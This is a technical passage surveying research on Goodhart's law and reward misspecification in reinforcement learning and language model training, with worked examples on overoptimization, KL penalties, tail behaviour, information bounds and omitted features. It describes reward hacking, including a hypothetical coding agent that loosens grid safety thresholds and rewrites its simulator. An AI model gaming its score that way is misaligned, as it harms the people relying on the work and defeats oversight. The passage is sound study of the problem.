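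Credit for progress can be harmless if it takes the right form. In potential shaping, designers assign each state $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$ to the reward for a move from $x$ to $x'$. Arriving in a promising state earns credit, and leaving it for a less promising one takes the credit back. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this shifts the total reward from a given starting state by a constant, which is the shift allowed by the rescaling rule, applied to totals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, in tasks with many steps, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward among an action's possible next states in a way that leaves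 its expected reward the same.

The check that trapped the agent rewarded every step it spent in the intermediate state. Suppose designers instead add 1 to the true reward when the agent enters that state and subtract 1 when it leaves. The added reward is just as coarse, taking only the values 1, 0 and −1. But over a long run it averages zero for every policy, so the long-run rankings don't change.

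## When further optimisation lowers the real result

A reversal between two policies does damage only if training moves from the better policy to the worse one. Training passes through many policies on its way to a high score, and performance on the goal may keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall. This last pattern is easy to miss because early checks show real improvement and the score keeps climbing after the improvement has ended.

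The best-known demonstration is a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of the goal, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models to score well on the imitations. The language models' gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. This pattern was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data, according to the summary by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

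Later work repeated the design, with more varied results. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences taken from a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In some runs the goal rose and then fell as $n$ grew. Where the score was at odds with the goal throughout, it was best to draw a single answer and not select at all.

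### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically, treating each policy as a point given by its visit counts, as in the previous section. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The score and the goal each have a direction in which they rise fastest, and the angle between these directions measures how far the score misrepresents the goal. When the angle is zero, the score and the goal rank all policies the same way.

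Suppose training always moves in the available direction that raises the score fastest. Inside the solid, this is the score's own direction, and if that is less than 90 degrees from the goal's direction, every step also raises the goal. Eventually some probability reaches zero and can fall no further, so training has reached a face of the solid and must move along it. The direction that raises the score fastest along the face may be more than 90 degrees from the goal's, in which case the goal falls. Each new face changes the direction again and reduces the score gained per unit of distance, so the goal becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

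For example, a marker might give muddled essays 0, plain and sound essays 1, and showy essays with little substance 2. A model starts by writing all three kinds equally often.

| | Rating | Quality | Share at start | Share at the face | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Showy | 2 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Average rating** | | | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
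| **Average quality** | | | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The rating rises fastest when showy essays replace muddled ones. Once no muddled essays remain, the rating can rise further only if showy essays replace plain ones, and quality falls below its starting level. If training adds a bonus for randomness and slowly reduces it, as some methods do, quality follows the same pattern more smoothly, rising from 0.47 to 0.51 and then falling to 0.40.

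Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between score and goal is at most $\theta$, training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ from which the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_s(\pi_{i+1})-J_s(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_s\rVert$$

The left side is the score gained per unit of distance between the two policies' visit counts, and $\lVert R_s\rVert$ is the largest such gain in any direction. To see where the sine comes from, suppose the path has swung $\varphi$ degrees away from the score's direction, so that its gain is $\cos\varphi$ times the maximum. A goal up to $\theta$ degrees from the score could be as much as $\varphi+\theta$ degrees from the path. The goal falls if its angle from the path exceeds 90 degrees, which is possible when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. In the essay example $\theta$ is about 67 degrees,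 so $\sin\theta$ is 0.92. The gain along the face is half the maximum, which is below that threshold, so the rule stops training at the face, where quality is 0.60.

Rounding alone produces a fairly small angle. Suppose a model can write many essays, with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the marker correctly sorts them into $k$ equal bands. In a one-step task like this, the cosine of the angle equals the correlation between score and quality across the possible essays, so $\sin\theta=1/k$. The angle is 30 degrees for two bands (a pass mark at 0.5) and about 11.5 degrees for five. A finer scale therefore lets training run longer before the rule stops it.

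Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small tasks and scores. The tasks included grids of up to 14 squares a side, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. The scores were blends of a random goal and an unrelated random function, and ranged from close to the goal to far from it. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. They write in the introduction that this happens "with high probability", but their later description, "common (albeit not universal)", fits a rate of about one in five much better. The rate also depends on the choice of blends, which were not coarsened copies of the goal, so it does not estimate how often pass marks cause a fall.

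With the right angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any goal within the angle could decline, although most of those goals would have kept rising. It also requires an upper limit on the angle, and if designers set that limit too low, the goal may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

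### Errors with long tails

Another line of theory concerns the kind of output that a very high score selects. It treats the score as the goal plus an error, $s=g+\xi$, so a high score can come from a good output or from a large error. The more extreme the score, the more its likely source depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the correlation between score and goal changes among the highest-scoring outputs as the selection gets stricter. The paper uses the term weak Goodhart when the correlation approaches zero, so that choosing still higher scores is useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, so that choosing higher scores does harm. In most of the paper's results, the error is independent of the goal.

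Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As the selection threshold increases, the average quality of the selected outputs rises and then levels off, at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at about 0.58 if it is 1. It levels off because an exponential tail shrinks by the same factor over every unit of distance. An output of quality 0 needs an error one unit larger than an output of quality 1 to reach the same threshold. With an average error of 1 and any threshold above 1, the output of quality 1 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to pass.

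A power law has a thicker tail. If the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks like $1/x^3$, a perfect output is eight times as likely as a worthless one to reach a score of 2, because it needs an error of 1 instead of 2. It is only 1.33 times as likely to reach a score of 11, and 1.03 times as likely to reach 101. At extreme scores, selection barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, so average quality falls back towards the 0.5 it had before any selection. This decline is the strong form. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit: choosing fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive, even if score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99.

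The goal can keep rising without limit even as its correlation with the score among top outputs fades to zero. This happens when goal and error are independent and both normally distributed. For example, when the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point of score still adds about 0.8 points of goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They redefine the weak and strong forms by what happens to the goal itself. In the weak form it stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it drops to its minimum.

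When the error is not independent of the goal, the result can be far worse than a return to the starting average. In one example, the goal value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and outputs with low goal values tend to have the largest errors. With one setting of the error's tail, outputs that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the average fall faster, so it offers no protection in this case.

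### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep training away from outputs where the score is wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty fails if the score has a heavy tail, that is, if the probability of higher and higher scores falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Their construction leaves the policy almost unchanged, except that it produces outputs scoring above a huge threshold $t$ with a small probability $c/t$. The average score then rises by about $c$ or more. For example, suppose $t$ is one million, $c$ is 10, and the starting policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The new policy produces an extreme output once in 100,000 attempts, which raises the average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003. If the scores instead had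 an exponential tail with mean 1, the same change would require a divergence of about 10, because the starting policy would produce such outputs far less often.

If the score's heavy tail comes from errors and the goal has a light tail, the average value of the goal hardly changes, because nearly every output is still drawn as before. As the threshold rises, the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, yet the policy is no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, so optimising the score can depart from the goal. Which policy results from training depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and divergence would more likely both grow large.

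They also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the best penalised policy's goal value grow without limit if the goal and error are independent and light-tailed, the goal is unbounded, and the score is continuous.

To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best input found 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of over 13, far less gain per unit of divergence than in the heavy-tailed construction. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out heavier tails further out.

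Light tails seem hard to reconcile with the decline Gao and his colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. They also accept that Gao's reward models may have had heavy tails.

### When the score has only a few values

A score that takes finitely many values is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But the favourable results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is impossible if the goal takes more values than the score. Under a pass mark, for example, every passing essay scores 1, so its error is 1 minus its quality.

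The best penalised policy can be worked out directly. Suppose 10 percent of a starting policy's outputs are true passes, 1 percent are false passes and 89 percent are failures. Training maximises the pass rate $P$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For any given $P$, the divergence is smallest if training keeps the original proportions among the passing outputs and among the failing ones, as in Dymetman's example in the opening section. The divergence is then

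$$P\ln\frac{P}{0.11}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{0.89}$$

Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{0.11}{0.89}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

Ten out of every eleven passes remain true passes, which gives the following path as the penalty shrinks:

| $\beta$ | Pass rate | True passes | False passes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 11% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.08 |
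| 0.5 | 47.7% | 43.4% | 4.3% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 1.90 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 2.21 |

At maximum optimisation pressure, about 91 percent of outputs are true passes and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.11)$, or about 2.2. True and false passes both become nine times as common. If a true pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the policy keeps improving unless a false pass does more than ten times as much harm as a true pass does good.

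The same reasoning covers every two-valued score. Let $g_1$ be the average quality of the starting policy's passing outputs and $g_0$ that of its failing ones. The average quality of the best penalised policy is

$$J_g=P\,g_1+(1-P)\,g_0$$

This is linear in the pass rate, so quality cannot rise and then fall. Quality rises steadily with the pass rate if the original passes were better on average than the original failures, which is always true of a correctly applied pass mark. It cannot exceed $g_1$, whereas the continuous score in the theorem lets the goal grow without limit. A score with three values is enough to produce a rise and then a fall, as in the showy essays example.

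If the goal is unbounded, bounding the score does not bound the possible loss. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose profits are clipped to a fixed range, so it has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Suppose the program loses 10 million dollars on one trade in a billion, and training raises this to one in 100,000 by making small losses with the same clipped score less frequent. The average score does not change, and the KL divergence is less than 0.0001, but the average loss from these trades rises from 1 cent to 100 dollars per trade made. The best penalised policy would not make this change, because it keeps the original proportions among tied outcomes, but other policies with the same score might.

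If quality always lies between 0 and 1, a small KL divergence does limit the damage. By Pinsker's inequality, average quality can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 0.007 for a divergence of 0.0001. At the divergence of 2.2 in the example above, the limit is larger than 1, so it doesn't restrict the change at all.

### How often the goal can turn

Finding the best place to stop would be much easier if the average goal could change direction only once. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that, for a family of selection methods each controlled by a single number, the average goal rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as that number increases. The theorem assumes a bounded goal and a continuous score without ties. It also assumes that when the number increases, the higher-scoring of any two outputs gains proportionally more probability.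 Best-of-$n$ meets these conditions when $n$ is treated as continuous.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a goal that equals 1 for outputs whose scores are between the 60.7th and 95.1st percentiles or above the 99.75th, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-$n$, the average goal value is 0.35 for $n=1$, 0.71 for $n=5$, 0.19 for $n=60$ and 0.99 for $n=2000$, so it changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with $n$.

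A weaker version is true for best-of-$n$. Let $r(u)$ be the average goal of outputs at score percentile $u$, written as a fraction. The best of $n$ outputs has an average goal of

$$J_g(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du=r(1)-\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n\,du$$

for smooth $r$, and this turns no more often than $r$ does. One turn is therefore the maximum if quality, read from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest, itself turns at most once. That is plausible for a reward model that is right about ordinary answers and wrong about the ones it rates most highly, but it needs checking.

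The corrected version also covers discrete scores, if ties are broken at random. A score with $m$ values gives $m$ levels of average quality, so the average quality of the selected output can change direction at most $m-2$ times as $n$ increases. A rating from 1 to 5 therefore allows up to three changes, and a score with two values allows none. In the example with 10 percent true passes, best-of-$n$ yields 63 percent true passes at $n=10$ and 90 percent at $n=40$, approaching the same 91 percent.

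Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, measures the goal on a sample of outputs and solves for the value of $n$ at which the goal stops improving. They also apply it to soft best-of-$n$, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable amount. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the score wrong for only the top 5 percent. From around $n=50$, the tuned soft version achieved about 10 percent more of the goal than ordinary best-of-$n$. If the goal can change direction more than once as $n$ grows, the equation may have several solutions, some of which may be low points. But a developer with such a sample can estimate the goal for every $n$ and choose the best.

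Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The score alone is indeed not enough to find that point, since the stopping rule requires the angle and HedgeTune requires measurements of the goal. Both become harder to obtain as systems produce outputs that nobody can evaluate reliably. Maier and colleagues also suggest that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default, because real errors are unlikely to meet the conditions for a better outcome. But those conditions, such as independent and light-tailed errors, are sufficient rather than necessary. In the example with false passes, the errors are not independent, yet the best penalised policies keep improving as optimisation increases.

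### Movement among tied outputs

Even with a two-valued score, training can produce a much worse policy than the best penalised one. With no KL penalty, or a very weak one, little keeps the ratio of true to false passes at ten to one.

The update rule from the opening section reinforces a passing output each time the model produces it, so common passing outputs receive more reinforcement than rare ones. Suppose each output $i$ has its own parameter $z_i$ and a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$. On average, training on the score alone changes the parameters at the rate

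$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(s_i-J_s)$$

For two passing outputs $a$ and $b$, which both score 1, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(p_a-p_b)(1-J_s)$$

The more common output's lead therefore keeps growing while the pass rate is below 1, even though both outputs have the same score.

Which way the mixture moves depends on how common the individual outputs are. Suppose the 10 percent of true passes consist of 100 different essays, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and the failures consist of 890 essays that are equally rare. The false passes are all copies of one template, which has a probability of 1 percent. True passes are ten times as common in total, but the template is ten times as common as any single true pass. Following the equations gives this path:

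| Pass rate | True passes | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 14% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 43.7% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 88.7% |

The goal rises slightly and then collapses. The straight-line result for two-valued scores does not apply, because this path does not consist of best penalised policies. If ten templates shared the 1 percent equally, each would be as common as a true pass, and the ratio of true to false passes would stay at ten to one. If each false pass were rarer than each true one, the mixture would shift towards true passes. Optimising a two-valued score can therefore depart from the goal, but a tie does not by itself force it to. The danger is greatest when good work is varied and one trick works repeatedly.

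A language model does not have a separate parameter for each output, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. This could speed up the drift or reverse it, depending on whether the model learns the trick or the skill more easily from the examples it samples. If a small batch happens to contain a false pass and no true ones, the update reinforces only the false pass.

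When outputs tie on the main score, a small extra reward can also determine which ones the model produces most often. Suppose training uses a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ and adds a bonus of 0.05 for short answers, and only the false passes are short enough to earn it. Without the bonus, 91 percent of outputs from the optimal policy under this penalty would be true passes. The bonus multiplies the odds of a false pass against a true one by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148, so about 94 percent of outputs are false passes, even though the bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for passing.

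The pass rate cannot show this movement because it counts true and false passes equally. Developers can detect it only by independently grading samples of passing outputs at several stages of training. In the template example, they would find that about 9 percent of passes are false at the start and nearly 99 percent are false when the pass rate reaches 90 percent.

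## How much of a goal a finite set of scores can convey

When developers grade samples independently, as the previous section recommends, each grade gives them a little more information about the goal. The amount depends partly on how many values a grade can take. A grade with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail mark therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a rating from 1 to 5 at most about 2.3. A million choices between two answers carry at most a million bits, which would fit in a 125-kilobyte file.

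In practice, labels carry less than this. If judges pick the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, each choice carries at most 0.19 bits, so a million choices carry at most 190,000 bits. A choice the designer could have predicted also adds little information.

Continuous labels also convey limited information, because markers make errors. Suppose essay quality follows a bell curve, and a marker's errors follow one half as wide. A graded mark then carries about 1.16 bits about the essay's quality. If the marker reports only pass or fail, with the pass mark set at the average, about 0.54 bits remain. Rounding therefore loses about half the information, and developers would need roughly two pass/fail marks, on different essays, to collect as many bits as one graded mark provides.

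### How many bits a safe score needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum number of bits a designer must supply. In the paper's model, the goal $g$ and the score $s$ each assign a number to every outcome, regardless of how the outcome came about. The designer fixes the score before anyone knows which outcomes will be achievable. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

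The mutual information between the goal and the score, $I(g;s)$, measures how much the score conveys about the goal. It is the average number of bits by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the goal. If the score depends on the goal only through a $k$-bit message from the designer, then $k\ge I(g;s)$. The message can be a written specification, a set of human choices or both. A reward model trained on a million choices therefore learns at most a million bits about the goal from them, even though its output is continuous.

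For example, suppose an agent will face one of a million essay questions, all equally likely. For each question, one in a thousand of the essays it could write is good, and knowing the good essays for one question gives no help with any other. If a fraction $V$ of the agent's essays are to be good, the score must satisfy

$$I(g;s)\ \ge\ N\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p}\right]$$

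where $N$ is the number of questions and $p$ is the fraction of possible essays that are good. For $V=0.9$ the bracket comes to 8.5 bits, so the designer must supply at least 8.5 million. With only a million bits, no score can lead the agent to write good essays more than about 16.5 percent of the time. A crude scheme shows why the figure is so low. It takes about ten bits to pick out one good essay among a thousand, so a million bits cover about 100,000 questions, and the agent has to guess on the rest.

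The general theorem replaces the number of questions with a quantity called attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent that knows its environment and aims for that outcome will achieve it, averaged over the environments it might face. In the example an outcome is a question together with an essay, and its attainability is one in a million because the question has to come up. Writing $d(V\,\|\,p)$ for the bracket above, the theorem states that

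$$I(g;s)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d\!\left(V^\dagger\,\Big\|\,\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome and $V^\dagger$ is the average goal value that the agent must reach. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the goal value when an agent maximises a score unrelated to the goal.

The theorem requires goal values to lie between −1 and 1 and $\bar V$ to be nonnegative. The goal values of outcomes must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and the range of achievable outcomes must give no information about which ones are good.

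The threshold $V^\dagger$, below which performance counts as catastrophic, lies between two reference points. The upper one is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the goal or the environment. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does no further harm. The lower one, $\bar V$, is the result when a highly capable robot maximises an arbitrary score and rearranges the world to suit it. If the score conveys fewer bits than the theorem requires, performance must fall below $V^\dagger$ on average over the goals and environments that the model allows, though a particular score could still turn out well.

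### Where the bound depends on its assumptions

Most of this requirement comes from the independence between outcomes. If the million questions fall into 1,000 topics, and the same essays are good for every question on a topic, the requirement drops from 8.5 million bits to 8,500. A second theorem in the paper covers this case, in which goal values are identical within known groups of outcomes and independent between them.

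Marklund and colleagues doubt that such generalisation would help much. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and whose score depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, in which case a group is no more attainable than one of its members. In the essay example, however, the outcomes in a group belong to different questions and can't be attainable together, so the group is a thousand times as attainable as any single outcome.

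Their estimate of millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent also seems to rest on the wrong quantity. They start from the terabytes it might take to write out one complete outcome, but the theorem is about the number of bits needed to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about ten bits, however long the full description is. The estimate would be right if safe outcomes were so rare that picking one out took nearly as much information as writing it out.

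The bound also requires the score to depend only on outcomes, not on the agent's actions. A score that gave 1 to the best uninformed policy and 0 to every other policy would contain no information about the goal, yet the agent would match the upper reference point. Scores that reward imitation avoid the bound in a similar way, but an agent trained to repeat known behaviour won't find a cure for cancer that nobody knew how to look for. Marklund and colleagues regard such discoveries as the main promise of very capable systems.

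Capability has two opposing effects in the theorem. The agent does harm because it knows its environment and maximises the score exactly. But an agent that can bring about more outcomes also has a higher $p_{\text{att}}$, which lowers the bound. If the essay writer could choose its own question, the designer would need to identify only one good essay, which would take about ten bits.

Fixing the score in advance takes many bits because the designer has to prepare for every question. A designer who could wait until the question was known would need only about 8.5 bits. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the agent's objective should keep changing as people see what the agent does, or as the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of.

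They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, some score and some small amount of optimisation pressure together beat the upper reference point, provided the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in reality. The reason is simple. Let the agent maximise its score under a KL penalty, and let $\lambda=1/\beta$ measure the optimisation pressure. As the pressure rises from zero, the average goal value changes at the rate

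$$\frac{dJ_g}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,g)$$

which is positive whenever score and goal are positively correlated under the starting policy. This is true of any correctly applied pass mark that some outputs pass and others fail. The law puts no lower limit on the gain, however, and gives no way to locate the point at which further optimisation does harm.

### What counts as a catastrophe

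In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers replace both reference points. They call their earlier kind of definition problematic because it relies on a guess about what an agent with an unrelated objective would achieve in a given environment. The new upper point is the baseline value $V^\varnothing$, which is what happens if nobody deploys an agent. The new lower point is the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if

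$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\varnothing$$

so $\eta$ measures how much of the benefit of past and continuing human activity the agent destroys. In their toy grid world the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 means that half of the benefit has gone. A robot that breaks a vase also does worse than the baseline, but its $\eta$ is tiny. In the game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, an orthogonal outcome might be a random arrangement of blocks. That would be a terrible loss to someone who had spent years on a city, though still better than what a malicious builder would produce.

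The new definition makes little difference to the theorem about bits. When all outcomes have independent goal values with the same average, any outcome selected without regard to the goal has that average as its expected value, so the old and new lower points are the same. The definition matters more for interpretation, because slight harm would count as catastrophe if the threshold were just below the baseline.

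*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses "catastrophic" in a stricter sense, for a score that drives the goal to its lowest possible value under every way of optimising it to the limit. The paper examines whether testing can rule out such scores. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A score that gives the correct value to the first three settings and 1 to the crash is catastrophic, but it passes any test that tolerates an error on one setting in four.

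Tolerance for errors increases if many outcomes are perfect. Suppose 30 of 100 outcomes have the maximum value of 1 and the rest take at least two other values. A score must then be wrong about at least 31 outcomes to be catastrophic. If it wrongly gave 1 to only the worst outcome, that outcome would tie with the 30 perfect ones, so optimisation could end in disaster but would not have to.

Making the score continuous doesn't remove the danger. Cross and colleagues consider any continuous goal on a bounded world with a continuous range of states, and any test that allows errors above some tolerance on a small share of sampled states. For every such goal and test, they construct a continuous score that passes the test and is still catastrophic. It follows the goal closely except for a thin spike at the worst state. The $2e$ bound on losses doesn't rule out catastrophe here, because the error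 at the spike is as large as it can be. The theorem shows only that such a score exists. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural and make no claim about how often training would produce anything like it.

### Features the score leaves out

A common and more predictable error is to leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. For a recommendation system, these include advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The score depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent can't increase every attribute indefinitely, so it takes resources from the attributes that the score omits.

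For example, let $a$ be the accuracy of a set of essays and $b$ their readability, each measured from a neutral level of 0. Effort spent on one can't be spent on the other, so $a+b\le 0$. The goal is $-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$, so improving either attribute matters less the better it already is. The score measures only accuracy.

| Accuracy $a$ (the score) | Readability $b$ | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
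| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

At first the score and the goal rise together because accuracy was more neglected than readability. Then the goal falls, by an amount that depends only on how unreadable an essay can become.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition for this to happen with every incomplete score. For each level $u$, the set of feasible states whose goal value is at least $u$ must be closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then fully optimising any continuous score that increases with each attribute it includes will eventually push the goal's value below any given level.

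The condition holds if the benefit of an attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and if some technical requirements are met. It fails if we replace the goal above with $a+2b$, because optimising a score that rewards only $b$ would then improve the goal indefinitely.

The loss can be much smaller when attributes cannot fall indefinitely. In the paper's recommendation example, the goal is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimising only revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces well-being and diversity to zero, for a total of 14.1. A system that started at 18 would therefore end up worse off, though 14.1 would be an improvement on a starting total of 8. The paper's example starts with high well-being and diversity, so it ends in a loss.

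Discreteness causes none of this, since the score may measure the included attributes perfectly. A pass mark can actually reduce the damage. If essays earn 1 for any accuracy of 0 or more, the agent in the table gains nothing by going beyond the second row. It might still do so, because all the later rows tie, but optimisation no longer forces it to. The theorem doesn't cover pass marks because it requires the score to keep increasing.

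Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies, assuming that the goal has diminishing returns and resources have rising costs. In one, the agent leaves every attribute the score omits unchanged. The score can then match the goal exactly over the states the agent may reach, but the agent has to avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to update the score. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either gives the agent a new score or switches it off. Updating guarantees nothing if the agent wastes resources, since it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. If the agent is efficient, the person should include the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. In the essay example, that means scoring accuracy until it brings the same benefit as readability, in the second row, and then stopping.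 Each update guarantees an improvement only near the current state, so the agent must not change the world faster than the person can respond. The person also has to know which attributes matter most at each point, and the agent must not interfere with the updates.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best feasible state. At each step, the score includes only the most and the least beneficial attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. This takes much less information at any one time than a complete score, but it requires continuing access to someone who can judge the whole goal.

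A score that includes every attribute people value can still depart from the goal if it weighs them wrongly. Cross and colleagues consider scores that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently from the goal. Suppose the goal is $2a+b$ and the score is $a+2b$. If $a$ and $b$ must be non-negative and satisfy $a^2+b^2\le1$, fully optimising the score achieves 80 percent of the best goal value. If the limit is $a+b\le1$ instead, optimising the score puts everything into $b$ and achieves 50 percent.

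Their general result is that, when the set of feasible combinations is bounded, the outcome can be as bad as, but no worse than, the least valuable state in which no attribute can improve without another declining. For a restaurant that wants to serve many meals and satisfy its customers, this might be the state with the most meals and no satisfaction at all. Optimising the score would at least never lead to a state worse in every respect than another feasible one.

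### Hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a broader claim. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. The argument builds on an economic model from 1991, in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Wang and Huang state five axioms:

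- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation reduces these $N$ dimensions to a smaller number, $K$.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The main result uses only the first four axioms, and these are not sufficient by themselves. In the model, the goal is a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, $W=\sum_i w_i q_i$. An evaluation that reported this sum would reduce many dimensions to one, as the second axiom requires, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designers want. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore does not by itself cause any loss.

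To reach this conclusion, Wang and Huang further assume that the agent acts as if each evaluated dimension had the weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and each unevaluated one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. A dimension's weight is $r_i$ in the evaluation and $w_i$ in the designers' real goal, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the unevaluated dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their importance, so they lose effort to the others.

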